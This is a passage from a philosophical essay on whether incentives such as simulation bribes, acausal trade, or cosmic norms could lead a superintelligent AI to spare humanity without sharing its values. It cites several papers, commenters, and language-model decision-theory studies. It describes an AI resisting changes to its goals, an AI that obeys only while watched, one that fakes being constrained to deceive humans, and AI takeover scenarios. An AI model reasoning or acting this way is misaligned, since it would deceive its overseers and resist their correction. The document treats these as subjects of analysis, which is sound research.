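Matolcsi also argues that Soares's estimate would make his own work on AI safety nearly pointless. Quantum chance helps to determine who is born, so if decades of it barely affect humanity's odds, one person's career can't affect them much, and Soares would do better to buy malaria nets. Soares answers that the outcome could be physically settled without anyone knowing which way, and that his choices matter in worlds that are sensitive to them. But he agrees that 75 coin tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, because they could change which people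 existed. This helps Matolcsi a good deal, because his argument for small concessions doesn't require success to be common, and the formula already allows for the number of losing civilizations that need help.

### Simulators with other demands

Other simulators might reward an AI for killing humans, or for something that has nothing to do with them. Suppose the maximizer gives a probability of 1% to simulators who offer a reward of a millionth for sparing humans, and 0.95% to simulators who offer the same reward for killing them. The expected rewards almost cancel, leaving half a billionth in favor of sparing humans, which is too little if sparing them means giving up one billionth. If the two probabilities are equal, these simulators give the maximizer no reason to spare humans or to kill them.

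Matolcsi admits that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it ignores them all, or obey the most likely ones even if they are unfriendly. He thinks both outcomes are unlikely. He argues that an AI that asks who would simulate Earth just before a takeover will think of Earth's descendants, and that those who share human values have at least as much reason to run such simulations as unaligned AIs do. He wrote the post partly so that an AI might read it and see that some humans really want to run these simulations.

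A commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objects that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also run simulations, to convince its younger self that killing humans is safe. If AIs win in 99 civilizations out of 100, each winning AI needs only one simulation for every 99 that a successful human civilization runs. But simulations where nothing is at stake wouldn't change an ideal maximizer's decision, since they make a simulation that rewards sparing humans and a real takeover less likely in the same proportion. The AI would have to reward the opposite behavior, and Matolcsi expects humans to offer more. Some humans would give many planets to save Earth, while the AI would be giving up resources only to get one planet back.

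A paperclip maximizer can't easily bribe its younger self, because it would have turned any planets it offered into paperclips anyway. An AI that cares about its own survival could, and Matolcsi worries that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy live forever.

Soares expects more competition from AIs elsewhere that offer their own trades. For example, an AI that wants staples might make paperclips on its last two planets if the maximizer makes staples on one of its own. A maximizer with many such offers for a planet will accept the best one, so humans would have to offer more than the planet's value as raw material.

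The case for expecting simulators to want humans spared depends on details of this particular situation. It is harder to say what simulators would want in general, and Matolcsi does not confidently guess what they might expect of humans. He tentatively concludes that people who are probably in a simulation should act much as they would otherwise.

### Evidence that the world is real

As an AI learns more, it may become confident that it is not in a simulation. In the worked example, the maximizer stops sparing humans once p falls below about 0.1%. p could fall gradually as the AI spread through space, since few simulators would bother to simulate whole galaxies for it.

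Matolcsi's answer is to require the AI to commit early, by altering its own code before it becomes much smarter. It forfeits the reward if it first tries to test whether its world is real. At that stage, altering itself has positive expected value even for a causal agent. The AI may later learn that it gave up a planet for nothing, but by then the commitment is part of its code. Its largest sacrifice, a delay to its first industrial expansion, also comes early, when it knows least about where it is.

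This works only if the AI can reliably bind its future self, which amounts to solving its own alignment problem. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, and thinks a sensible AI would want to solve that problem before building smarter successors. An AI that complied without binding itself would be much less safe. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes an engineered worldview, "Simulation Theology", for AI systems, compares today's systems to psychopaths who follow the rules in prison but exploit people when they expect not to get caught. Similarly, an AI that spares humans only because someone may be watching has a motive to stop if it concludes that no one is.

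Simulators could interfere with the AI's sensors or reasoning, which would make it harder for the AI to trust evidence about whether it is in a simulation. But the AI's own nature might still provide some evidence. Matolcsi wants every simulated being to end up glad it exists. If people accidentally built an AI that was permanently miserable, it could infer that no simulator with his principles would have created it, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap because he would rather not create such a being, even to protect Earth.

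### Goals that outsiders can and cannot satisfy

The reward R depends on what the AI wants. An AI might care only about the people in its own world, and lose interest if it learned that they were actors. Another might want to do something so cruel that no decent simulator would give it a planet. In such cases, Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI values as much. For example, an AI that loves fox hunting might accept 30 planets with robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones. He doubts that a deal is always possible.

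Bargaining is much easier with an AI whose goal is resource-satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources can almost fully meet it. An AI that cares only about its own survival might get nearly everything it wants from a server that nobody will ever switch off, so R could be close to 1. It might lose almost nothing by giving up half the universe, a concession that would be ruinous for the paperclip maximizer. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to hand power to a successor aligned with humans. If it did, he would guarantee its survival. If it only spared humans, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it did neither, at most 25%. Other simulators could make similar offers, though, so humans might not get the whole universe.

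A decade earlier, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggested giving an AI a goal that outsiders could satisfy using few resources. He worried that a paperclip maximizer might be hard to trade with, because it might value only the paperclips it makes itself or might discount the possibility that it is in a simulation. So he proposed adding a second goal, that other AIs throughout the cosmos each build a "cookie", such as a particular small data file. The AI can't build those cookies itself, but another superintelligence could build one using almost no resources.

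Leaving out a tiny extra term, the combined utility function is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is the original goal, U₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much cookies matter. Suppose the maximizer controls 100 billion galaxies and γ is 0.1. If 1% of alien AIs build a cookie in return for influence, U rises by 0.1%, so the maximizer would give up about 100 million galaxies for this. Bostrom's figure is a billion, ten times what his formula gives. Suppose the aliens capture only 1% of the gain, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the say among them. Humans would still get about 100 galaxies.

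These rewards rely on acausal trade, so they would not influence an agent that uses causal decision theory. The cookie also has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a human-level civilization, so that the AI trades only with partners that can deliver something. And the designers must manage to install this second goal even if they fail to install the first.

### Whether anyone would pay

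An AI that follows causal decision theory may have reason to accept Matolcsi's offer, but a human civilization that follows the same theory would have no reason to keep it. Once people have survived, running the simulations and rewarding the AIs cannot cause anyone in a failed civilization to live. They need some other reason, such as a promise, concern for people in other worlds combined with a noncausal decision theory, or a belief that they owe it to those who were less lucky.

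Matolcsi promised to contribute resources himself, in case his future self no longer feels the fear that makes the trade attractive now. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that people today can't bind their successors, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honor the vow if it covered only one part in a hundred million. Wei Dai answered that such a share would matter more to future utilitarians, for whom additional resources don't lose value as they do for a rich person today. A commenter who posts as Buck advised against any firm promise because acausal trade could be dangerous, and suggested promising only to think carefully about it.

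Doubt about the promise reduces p, but perhaps not enough to change the maximizer's decision. If the maximizer thinks only half of the successful civilizations would keep the promise, p in the worked example falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the expected reward is still about five times what the maximizer would give up by sparing humans. Not everyone has to agree to provide the reward, since a small minority could provide all of it.

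Future people might also decide that running the simulations is wrong, because the simulations would contain an AI that may be conscious and perhaps billions of conscious humans living through a takeover. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or unconscious imitations of people and, if that proves impossible, to give the simulated people an afterlife. Some commenters think the simulations are unnecessary because future people could trade acausally with AIs whose behavior they can predict. But if nobody ran any simulations, a causal AI that knew this would be sure that its world was real and would have no reason to comply.

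## Whether obedience through incentives contradicts the orthogonality thesis

A paperclip maximizer that spares humans in the hope of gaining ten planets still wants only paperclips. Bostrom expects this kind of prudential compliance from superintelligences, whereas moral compliance may depend on "intrinsic moral motivations". A better-informed civilization should be more inclined to act on robust prudential reasons, he says, but greater knowledge does not guarantee moral motivation.

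### Agreement in conduct

Wei Dai, who questioned Matolcsi's promise, had made a similar distinction in an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In the first alternative, most intelligent beings in the multiverse have similar preferences, because there are facts about what one should prefer and civilizations that spread between galaxies tend to discover them. Paperclip maximizers occasionally arise, but they stay minor or are defeated by more sophisticated minds. In a later alternative, there are no such facts, and what a person concludes on reflection may depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee first. Wei Dai adds that the first alternative does not cover a "grand acausal bargain" in which most beings merge their preferences, because the list is about what one should value and a bargain is a form of cooperation.

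An observer might not be able to tell whether two machines share the same final goals or are cooperating under a bargain. After a grand bargain, the paperclip maximizer and the pi calculator would both work toward the same mixture of paperclips and digits. But the maximizer would be producing digits in exchange for paperclips elsewhere, and would stop if the bargain collapsed. If the machines shared final goals, they would both value the mixture for its own sake and wouldn't need a bargain.

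A later post, *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025), objects that the two subjects are hard to distinguish in practice and often give similar results. It describes two AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide against occupying many star systems. Suppose Angel-4 decides this because of acausal trade, and DeepSaint-2 because it thinks the systems should be left for whatever may evolve there. They will behave alike as long as the trade benefits Angel-4. The distinction is still real before anyone can observe it, because Angel-4 would launch its ships if it became convinced that it had no trading partners, and DeepSaint-2 would not.

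A defender of the orthogonality thesis can therefore accept the whole prudential argument and treat obedience to cosmic norms as another case of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's 2012 argument that a superintelligence would want unlimited resources mainly concerned one with no significant rivals. He noted that a latecomer might find that competitors already held everything within reach. A sensible agent would take cosmic norms into account, as it would the presence of competitors.

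Philosophers used arguments of this type long before anyone worried about AI. Sharadin (2024) gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading of Kant, people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls argued that people with different ideas of a good life all have reason to secure a fair share of certain basic goods. Sharadin calls these arguments optimistic because they recommend conduct that most people would approve of, and contrasts them with Bostrom's pessimistic argument that almost any superintelligence would have reason to seize resources. Bostrom's more recent cosmic-norm argument is optimistic in this sense. Both of his arguments can be sound, but a superintelligence could then have one reason to take a neighbor's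 galaxy and another not to, and it could act on only one of them.

### How far instrumental convergence goes

If obeying cosmic norms is a case of instrumental convergence, doubts about instrumental convergence apply to it too. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help an agent achieve most goals, and that intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains why the second does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to earn it, because the effort and the risk of failure outweigh what the money is worth to them. Similarly, a cosmic host's goodwill could be useful to almost any superintelligence, but not useful enough to justify obeying the host's norms.

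Gallow tests instrumental convergence on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could go, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it satisfies her. She chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that she does A. The numbers favor no world in advance, and knowing one of them tells nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that for any two acts Sia is just as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. That applies to obeying and defying the host as much as to any other pair.

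Some biases appear when Sia has more than two options. For example, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's score on this measure is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it might produce. An act certain to produce one world scores 1, and an act equally likely to produce any of four worlds scores 0.5. Higher-scoring acts have more extreme expected utilities, so they are more often the best option, and also more often the worst. It is hard to guess whether obeying or defying an unobserved host would score higher.

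Sia is also biased toward choices that give her more choices later, and this bias matters more for cosmic norms. Suppose that defying the host leads to one outcome, while obeying lets Sia pick from nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, her favorite will be among the nine 90% of the time, and she will obey. A host that offered a wide variety of rewards could therefore get most agents with random preferences to obey. But many norms work by forbidding things. If seven of the ten outcomes were available only to an agent that defied the host, Sia would obey 30% of the time.

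Real AIs will not have random desires, and Gallow concludes that people need to study empirically what AIs are likely to want. More resources do help with goals such as making paperclips or calculating digits. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such an agent has the most to gain by taking everything, and nobody nearby can punish it. Cosmic norms would have to restrain it when its other instrumental reasons for taking power are strongest.

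Sharadin objects that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. On this account, doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given X than given Y. Brett, for example, is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this makes him dangerous only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any AI has reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, which is not very worrying. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be worrying, but many goals don't provide one. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

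The gum example is less clear than it looks, because someone determined to get the gum could spend the million dollars making sure the store was open, just as Bostrom's agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check its work. But "rather than what?" is still a good question to ask about cosmic norms. Almost any superintelligence has reason to obey them rather than fight every other civilization at once. It is harder to say whether it has reason to obey them rather than quietly take a little more than they allow, because that depends on what it wants and on how likely others are to detect or predict the violation.

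### Where the incentive runs out

An AI that obeys in return for a reward will give up only so much to do so. In the simulation example, the paperclip maximizer would give up far less than an AI that wanted only to survive. Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which could depend on its decision theory and on how resource-satiable its goals are. Since resource-satiability is a feature of goals, AIs with different goals would still behave differently, and one might comply with a norm while another, offered the same reward, did not.

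Some of the incentives also depend on ignorance. Gallow describes a case in which a reliable predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would later hand over one. Sia wants only paperclips and reasons evidentially. If she doesn't know the prediction, she will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that she received the 100. If she learns the prediction first, she gains nothing by handing one over and will refuse, so the predictor will have given her nothing. She can give up 90 paperclips in advance to avoid being told. If she can't trust herself to stick to a plan, this is her best option, and it leaves her with nine. If she can bind herself, she keeps the 90, learns the prediction, hands over one paperclip anyway, and ends up with 99.

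A superintelligence might obey cosmic norms because it does not know whether it is in a simulation or how its power compares with that of others. It might then investigate and stop obeying, or it might avoid finding out. It could also commit itself to obeying while it is still uncertain, which Matolcsi would require for a reward. Knowledge is useful for most goals, so an agent with a general interest in it would need a specific reason not to investigate.

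An agent that obeys only because of an incentive will stop if the incentive ends, even if it is fully informed. In his notes on ethics, Bostrom says that people may be morally defective if they conform to moral norms only for instrumental reasons, such as fear of punishment. He suggests that psychopaths may be about as good as anyone else at predicting how people will react, but lack the motivation others have internalized. He also says that if law were perfect and comprehensive, there would be little need for morality. By the same reasoning, a host that detected and responded to every violation would not need to care about the maximizer's motives. Those motives matter where enforcement has gaps, and the gaps are very large if there is a region the host cannot see or reach.

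The norms might even concern motives directly. In a 2024 draft, Bostrom warns that the host may scrutinize how an agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself. He suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong and that "Game theory may be morally suspect." A paperclip maximizer can't satisfy a norm against such calculation by calculating that compliance would produce more paperclips. It would have to become a different kind of agent, though it might have an incentive to do that too.

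### When incentives change goals

Bostrom calls it "intrinsification" when an agent comes to value for its own sake something that at first only led reliably to rewards. For example, a child who shares toys to avoid a scolding may grow into an adult who enjoys sharing. If this happened to AIs, an AI that first obeyed out of prudence could keep obeying after the incentive was gone.

Bostrom notes that certain emotions and biases promote intrinsification in humans, and an AI might not have them. A mature maximizer would also resist intrinsification, as it would any change that would lead to fewer paperclips, so the process is more plausible early in training. It also seems to require rewards that the agent experiences. Simulators could provide these, but a civilization that makes paperclips where the maximizer will never observe them can't reinforce its behavior.

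Gallow's model gives some support to the idea that agents resist changes to their goals. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep her present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires could lead to two possible worlds, while changing them could lead to only one. If she is equally likely to rank these three worlds in any order, the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds.

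Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to take the means to anything it still wants. They may be right that the changed agent is not irrational. But an agent that is deciding whether to allow the change still has the old goal, and if that goal is to make paperclips, it can predict that the change would lead to fewer of them.

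In some situations, though, the old goal itself favors a change. In 2012 Bostrom listed four:

- Others can perceive the agent's goals and will not make deals with an agent they distrust.
- Others have preferences about what the agent wants.
- The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Storing or processing part of a complicated goal costs more than that part is worth.

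A cosmic host could create either of the first two situations. For example, a paperclip maximizer might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let potential partners verify the change.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how an AI could have reason to change its own goal. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that once she has done so, the AI will gain nothing by keeping its promise, so she treats it badly. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, she would trust it. The AI will make such a change only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better. In most cases, it must also care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

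The AI would do even better if it could fake the change. Potential partners know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI that really has changed must also worry that its earlier self hid a program that will restore the old goal. In the paper's opening story, a former paperclip maximizer uses considerable computing power to search itself for such a program, and briefly considers destroying itself to be safe.

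Miller and colleagues expect the strongest effects where many AIs compete for scarce resources and any that falls slightly behind will die. Each AI could gain an advantage by giving a little less weight to its original goal and a little more to being a trustworthy ally or a poor target for blackmail. Unless the AIs found a way to limit this competition, the survivors could end up with nearly the same utility function. A stable mix of types, such as aggressive and passive AIs, is also possible. A paperclip maximizer's weight on paperclips would probably not fall to zero, because a careful maximizer would first make itself refuse later changes that would be losses by the standard of its original goal.

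These changes depend partly on intelligence, because a smarter AI understands game theory better, so Miller and colleagues regard them as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. They limit the challenge to a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The challenge does not apply to a weak version, on which each combination is possible in at least some suitable environment. Bostrom defended a claim about logical possibility, which is closer to the weak version.

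The goal changes in these examples also illustrate the orthogonality thesis. The maximizer alters its goal because it expects to produce more paperclips that way, and a staple maximizer under the same pressure would do the same to get more staples. Neither discovers that its original goal was mistaken. The process also doesn't make good goals likely. In another of the paper's examples, two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that gives itself an extreme aversion to receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. The examples do undermine the assumption that an intelligent agent will always keep the goal it started with.

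According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment has no reason to change. If there is a cosmic host, a new superintelligence may never be that powerful at the largest scale, even if it rules its own galaxy. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that expects to meet its equals someday might consider what its treatment of life on Earth will reveal to them about its goals. This could give it a prudential reason to spare humans that doesn't involve simulations or acausal cooperation.

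Civilizations that never meet can't inspect each other's goals, so an agent could not earn their trust by changing its own. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that uses evidential decision theory and adopts the goal of helping similar agents elsewhere, because its doing so is evidence that they will too. He adds that the agent could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had that goal. So a paperclip maximizer could cooperate with distant civilizations while remaining a paperclip maximizer.

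### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to derive moral conduct from rational choice alone. According to Moore's *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Gauthier starts with a rational, self-interested agent that maximizes its own utility, and tries to derive principles of morality or justice from there. The agent may want almost anything, and the argument does not assume that it cares about others.

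Gauthier contrasts two ways of pursuing one's aims. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that best serves its aims, even if that means breaking an agreement. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements, but only with those it expects to keep them too. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument is that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility an agent can get in practice when dealing with others who have it. Gauthier holds that once an agent has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when cheating would bring more utility.

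An obvious objection is that it would be better still to be a straightforward maximizer that looks constrained. Gauthier replies that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. Whether constraint pays then depends on how good those judgments are. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which each party can pay $10 to give the other $30. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one. In a meeting with a random stranger, a constrained maximizer can expect

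20rp − 10(1 − r)q

dollars, and a straightforward maximizer can expect 30rq. Constraint is the better policy if

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

Recognition has to be more than twice as likely as deception if half the population is constrained, and more than six times as likely if only a tenth is.

Humans may often meet this condition, since most are poor liars and they gossip. A superintelligence dealing with humans probably would not, because it could make q almost as high as p. It would then do better to seem constrained for as long as it needed human trust. Superintelligences might be much better at detecting one another's lies, but they would also be much better at deception.

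Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) gives a reason for restraint that does not depend on the risk of being found out. Drescher argues that an act can be a means to an outcome it doesn't cause, if the outcome depends on the act as a reliable prediction depends on what it predicts. He would take only one box in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes were transparent and he could see the million dollars. He applies the same reasoning to ethics. Someone deciding how to treat others can regard that decision as linked to how others who reason the same way will treat them. Self-interest then supports something like the Golden Rule, even toward people who will never learn what was done.

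The objection about appearances mostly fails between civilizations that never interact. The pi calculator never sees the maximizer's public behavior or its code, so the maximizer cannot create a false impression. The pi calculator can only work out what an agent in the maximizer's situation would do. If the maximizer plans to benefit from cooperation and give nothing back, an accurate model of it will include that plan. If the pi calculator reasons the same way, the maximizer's decision to cheat is evidence that the pi calculator will cheat as well.

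The answer is much weaker when a superintelligence deals with humans. They can't predict its choices accurately, and they reason so differently from it that its decision is little evidence of what theirs will be. They mostly have to judge it by what it shows them, so it can again benefit from deceiving them. Drescher's argument also depends on a view of rational choice that causal decision theorists reject.

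## What the incentive argument assumes that all advanced agents share

Drescher's argument gives a reason for restraint only to agents that share his view of rational choice. The rest of the prudential argument does not assume that superintelligences end up with the same values, but it may also work only for agents that already share a decision theory, a kind of goal or a picture of the universe. If so, it still assumes convergence, though less obviously.

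One critic has arranged the assumptions in Bostrom's paper as a ladder, in which each depends on those before it:

1. Some notion of rationality applies to superintelligences and alien civilizations.
2. At least some of these civilizations can coordinate at scale, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of these preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
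5. A superintelligence can discover what the preferences are.

Even the first assumption is open to doubt. Simple rules that suit an animal's surroundings can outperform elaborate reasoning. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution has no general tendency to produce humanlike intelligence, and that dolphins lack radio telescopes partly because they don't need them. But a civilization that can influence whole galaxies has presumably learned to plan, however unusual its ancestors were. These doubts are therefore more about how many members a cosmic host has than about whether its members can reason about each other.

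The second assumption combines four conditions that must all hold for civilizations that never meet to coordinate: their decision theories respond to correlation, their goals concern distant regions, they make similar estimates of which other agents exist and how much each counts, and they divide the gains in compatible ways. Agents that can meet, or that live in a simulation, need less in common because others can reward or penalize them directly.

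### A decision theory that responds to correlation

A causal decision theorist that wants paperclips everywhere would respect a neighbor that could retaliate, and it might obey a simulator, but it would ignore norms backed only by civilizations it can't affect. An evidential agent with the same goal, differing only in how it reasons about means, might comply with those norms.

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it leaves open which decision theory an intelligent agent will have. Bostrom's definition of intelligence also leaves this open, because it includes skill at finding means to ends, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what counts as a means. Perhaps one theory is correct and any superintelligence would discover it. Agents would then converge in rationality, but their goals could vary as much as before. This argument would also avoid the main gap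 in the moral-truth argument, because an agent that wants paperclips already has a motive to adopt a better way of getting them.

A milder gap remains because a causal agent would judge a new decision theory by what adopting it would cause, and adopting one has no effect on a civilization that will never observe it. Even a very intelligent causal agent could fully understand the case for cooperating with distant civilizations and still see no reason to act on it.

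The norms could survive some disagreement of this kind. In the earlier example with a million other maximizers and a million pi calculators, a cooperating maximizer expected to lose 30,000 paperclips because the other maximizers cooperated and gain 60,000 because the pi calculators did. If half of each group reasoned causally, both figures would halve and the maximizer would still gain by cooperating. If half of the pi calculators but none of the maximizers reasoned causally, the gain would fall to 30,000 and no longer exceed the loss. The argument therefore requires that enough of the agents with other goals respond to correlation, but not that every superintelligence share a decision theory.

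### Decision theories in language models

Language models provide some evidence about whether more capable systems favor one decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice carries information about similar agents or about a prediction. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

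According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores also gave more evidential answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, which scored higher on both measures when they used more computation to answer. Researchers behind the dataset later found that the correlation between capability and rejecting causal answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all models.

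More capable models' better understanding of each scenario does not explain the whole trend. Overall capability still helped to predict a model's attitude after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. This counts against the explanation that all models lean equally toward evidential answers and the more capable ones are just better at working out what those answers are.

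The trend may not be toward evidential decision theory specifically. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, one of the people behind the dataset points out that evidential and functional decision theory almost always agree on these questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that the recommendation matched the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory gave the same answer as causal theory, and it followed functional theory in 10. Evidential and functional theory both support cooperation with near-copies, but functional theory's implications for agents that are only somewhat similar are less clear.

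Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will follow causal theory more than evidential theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model could answer no because it thinks the warning is unnecessary.

A more serious difficulty is that the models' answers may come from human writing. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took only one box. A commenter noticed that some answers used the name "Omega" for the predictor, which is common on LessWrong but not among academic philosophers. The author agreed that this was evidence of LessWrong's influence, but was surprised that no answer mentioned functional decision theory, which is popular there. Philosophers are divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the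 most common answer was to take both boxes, at about 39%.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, varied the size of the prize. All seven models took one box when the prize was $1 million, and only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both when it fell to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the smaller prize makes one box worth about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010, so an evidential agent should also switch. Grok worked out roughly these figures and still took one box. Its answer looks more like a repetition of the famous solution than an application of evidential theory. Some of the others may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case taking one box still brings a dollar more.

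Training can also push a model's views the other way, toward causal decision theory. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which both players get one point if both cooperate and none if both defect. They scored each answer by how it would do against other answers from the same model, then reinforced those that did better than average. In any mixed group, defectors score higher than cooperators, so training favored defection even though a group of cooperators outscores a group of defectors. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. A superintelligence's decision theory, like its goals, could depend on how its developers trained it.

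Models differ in behavior as well as in opinion. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

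The models that cooperated mostly did so for prudential reasons. An automated judge often found appeals to their own payoff in their reasoning, but almost none to the total welfare of both players. As similarity rose, more of them reasoned that two similar players would choose alike. This behavior fits the prudential argument. But GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence, as a causal theorist would, even when told that the two were 100% similar.

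Kundu and colleagues also describe an equilibrium that covers both ways of reasoning. A shared strategy is stable if no player would gain by leaving it, assuming each other player makes the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' choices as fixed. When b is 1, only the best shared strategy is stable. In the game where each player can pay $10 to give the other $30, keeping the money stops being stable once b exceeds one third.

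For a symmetric game with n players, the same similarity b between every pair, and a gap R between a player's best and worst payoffs, a stable strategy leaves each player at most

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

below the best shared strategy. With b = 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5% of R for two players and more than 99% for 101 players. This is a worst case over many kinds of game, so it does not contradict the earlier result that weak correlations can add up in a large universe. But Kundu and colleagues also found in practice that cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

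### Goals that concern distant regions

A paperclip maximizer might use evidential decision theory but care only about paperclips in its own galaxy. Its choice may be excellent evidence about what distant pi calculators will do, but they can't make paperclips in that galaxy. The benefit b in the cooperation condition is therefore zero, and no correlation is strong enough to justify any sacrifice.

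An agent that wants only its own reward has the same problem, since a civilization it will never meet can't raise its reward. But in a simulation it might be extremely obedient, because the simulators could control its reward directly. A distant civilization might still influence the agent by building an exact copy of it and rewarding the copy. That depends on whether the agent's goal treats the copy as "I", which its designers may never have considered.

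This assumption is about final goals, so the orthogonality thesis bears on it directly. If a superintelligence can have more or less any final goal, it can have one limited to a single galaxy or reward signal. Cooperation without contact therefore can't give every superintelligence, whatever its goals, a reason to comply. On this point, the charge that the argument assumes convergence is correct, but the assumption is much weaker than the old claim that superintelligences would converge on moral values. Agents that want paperclips, digits of pi or happiness can all meet it, as long as they want these things everywhere.

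Both of these agents have indexical goals, meaning goals that refer to the agent itself or its own place. Bostrom thinks it is very shaky to infer that building one more superintelligence is fair to the cosmic host because it just adds another member from the same mix. This inference assumes that humanlike civilizations built every member of the host, that no member has an indexical goal, and that every goal humans might give a superintelligence already exists in the host. But the host might have other origins, or its norms might give more weight to members with more power. Its members might also have indexical goals. If every member wants high reward for itself, the members would prefer a new AI that wants them to get high reward.

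Indexical goals can still be easy to satisfy. An agent that controls 100 galaxies and needs only one for nearly everything it wants might give up 50 for a slight chance of some benefit. Similarly, the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips gains so little from its extra checks that even a small penalty could make it stop checking. Bostrom suggests that giving a superintelligence a resource-satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want.

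However, a resource-satiable goal mainly reduces what an agent gives up by complying, and doesn't guarantee that the agent gains anything. If the agent with 100 galaxies cares only about its own galaxy and already holds it securely, distant civilizations have nothing to offer it. It might leave the other 99 alone, but it would have no reason to follow a norm about how to treat the inhabitants of its own galaxy.

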